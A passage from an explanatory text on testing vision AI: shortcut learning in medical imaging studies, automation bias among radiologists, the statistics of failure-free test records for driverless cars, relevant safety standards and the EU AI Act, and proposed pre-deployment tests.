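Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with ink before photographing or removing it, so the ink can become part of the image's background. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network for Melanoma Recognition*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affects a convolutional network already approved for use in Europe. They gave the network images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink, and then cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

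| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 15.9% |
| With ink | 100% | 54.2% |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 100% | 2.8% |

Ink marks on the skin increased the number of harmless moles mistaken for melanomas from 17 to 58. The lesions were the same with and without ink, so this is better evidence of a shortcut than a comparison between different patients would be. Doctors had probably marked melanomas more often than harmless moles in the training images. This error might lead to unnecessary surgery, but not to a missed melanoma.

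A network can also use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could tell which of these two systems an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy.

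In the earlier odds calculation, recognizing an X-ray as Mount Sinai's multiplies the odds of pneumonia by more than 40 before the network uses any information about the lungs. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Patients and labels also differed between the hospitals, so the fall doesn't prove that the network used the hospital as a cue. But the network was able to identify the hospital system, and doing so would have improved its predictions on the training images.

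During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups built training sets that combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks trained on such data were nearly perfect on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers traced the predictions to features such as text markers near the edge of the X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders. When they used a second network to turn images of one class into the other, it altered some of the same irrelevant features.

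Later work suggests that networks can easily find such cues in medical images. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee joint is unlikely to reveal either habit directly, so the networks probably used traces of the clinic, the X-ray machine or the patient's age and sex. A score well above chance therefore doesn't show that a model uses the medical sign its developers intended.

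A doctor who checks the program's answer can catch such errors, but may also be misled by them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms shown with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% and 46% of the time. Human review is therefore not an independent safeguard against the program's errors.

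Radiologists and AI can still work well together, given a suitable program and procedure. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The program estimated each woman's risk from her mammogram. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, whereas standard practice used two for every woman. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False positives were about as common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. The trial is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it measured what happened to patients when clinics used the whole procedure, though it covered only one program in one country's screening service.

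### What a clean record can show

The earlier estimate of death-free test miles is one case of a general rule. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from setting the chance of a clean record to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

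The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would show only that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count.

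The strongest evidence about Waymo concerns injuries because deaths are rare. Average American drivers would cause about two deaths over 170 million miles, and a fleet that was equally dangerous would have a 16% chance of causing none. At the 2015 rate of 78 injuries per 100 million miles, the same distance would produce about 130 injuries, enough to detect a large difference.

The bound holds only for independent trials, which images from a moving car are not. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in every frame of 100 recorded encounters, each lasting three seconds at 30 frames a second. Treating all 9,000 frames as separate trials gives a limit of 3/9,000, or about 0.033%. If the frames of one encounter always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 100 trials and the limit is 3%, 90 times higher.

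The truth usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

effective *n* = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

where *m* is the number of frames in each encounter and ρ is the correlation between them. With *m* = 90 and ρ = 0.5, the 9,000 frames are worth about 198 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 1.5%. Recording the same encounters at a higher frame rate would barely change it. Recording new pedestrians in new places would.

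A change in conditions also weakens the limit. Suppose a car completes 3,000 trials without a failure, 90% by day and 10% at night. Its average failure rate is then at most 0.1%, but all of the remaining risk could be at night, where the rate might be as high as 1%. If the car later does half its driving at night, its overall failure rate could reach 0.5%, five times the original limit. The trials set no limit for conditions they did not include, such as snow.

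Similarly, miles driven on older software are evidence about a new version only if we assume the update did no harm. Waymo's cars committed violations after a software update meant to correct their behavior around school buses, which shows why fixes also need testing.

### What standards and law require

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Traditional safety engineering concentrates on parts that break. Developers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions, such as glare or unusual clothing, and try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous situations. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

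ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies a similar approach to machine learning in vehicles. Developers must state safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit its intended use, and monitor it after release. Under UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, developers must make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers choose the tests and thresholds, so the value of the argument depends heavily on whether they have looked for evidence against it.

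The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, which includes resilience to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings. Developers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Other articles require data that reflect the setting where people will use the system, and human oversight that takes account of automation bias.

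These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval law. The Act's robustness requirements don't apply to them directly, but lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write new rules under that law.

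None of these documents sets a maximum rate at which a system may miss pedestrians in front of cluttered shopfronts, so developers have to choose a limit, justify it and design a test that could reveal a failure.

### Tests to run before deployment

The experiments on clutter, backgrounds and unknown objects suggest four tests that a developer or a hospital could run before using a vision system.

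| Test | On the road | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the background | The same pedestrian in front of a wall, a hedge and a shopfront | The same mole with and without ink; X-rays with the edge markers covered |
| Vary the clutter | More or fewer mannequins, railings and reflections, at several distances | Tubes, wires, jewelry and implants in different positions |
| Report the worst conditions | Results for each combination of light, weather and clothing | Results for each hospital, scanner and group of patients |
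| Include unknown objects | Fallen loads, loose animals, people in costume | Diseases outside the program's list; images of the wrong body part |

The background test should use pairs of images that differ only in background, as in Winkler and colleagues' study of ink. It should also include the background without the target, to expose a detector that always reports a pedestrian. To test the effect of clutter, testers should keep at least one kind out of the training images.

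With 20 lux of street lighting, the Mazda in the IIHS tests reduced its speed by 84% for black clothing, 62% for the reflective jacket, about 34% for white clothing and 0% for the reflective strips. The average of 45% hides the most important result, that the car didn't slow down at all for the reflective strips.

Reporting each condition separately requires many more trials. Four outfits, three levels of lighting and two directions of crossing make 24 combinations. Three trials of one combination without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 63%. To limit the possible failure rate to 1% for every combination, testers would need about 300 trials of each without a failure, or 7,200 in total. They are unlikely to run that many with a real car and mannequin. Simulation can supply most of the trials if testers repeat a sample on a track and check that the results agree.

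For unknown objects, the test should measure what the whole system does. If there is a mattress on the road, the car should be scored on whether it stops safely, whether it labels the mattress "unknown" or "vehicle". Testers also need to count false alarms over many hours of ordinary driving. In a clinic, testers can do the equivalent by running the program on current patients for a few weeks without showing its answers to doctors, then comparing those answers with the eventual diagnoses.

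Testers should record the outputs of perception, planning and human supervision separately in every trial. If a car passes a stopped school bus, they could then tell whether the software missed the stop arm, detected it but drove on, or received a wrong answer from a human supervisor. Each fault needs a different repair, which testers can check by rerunning the same trials.
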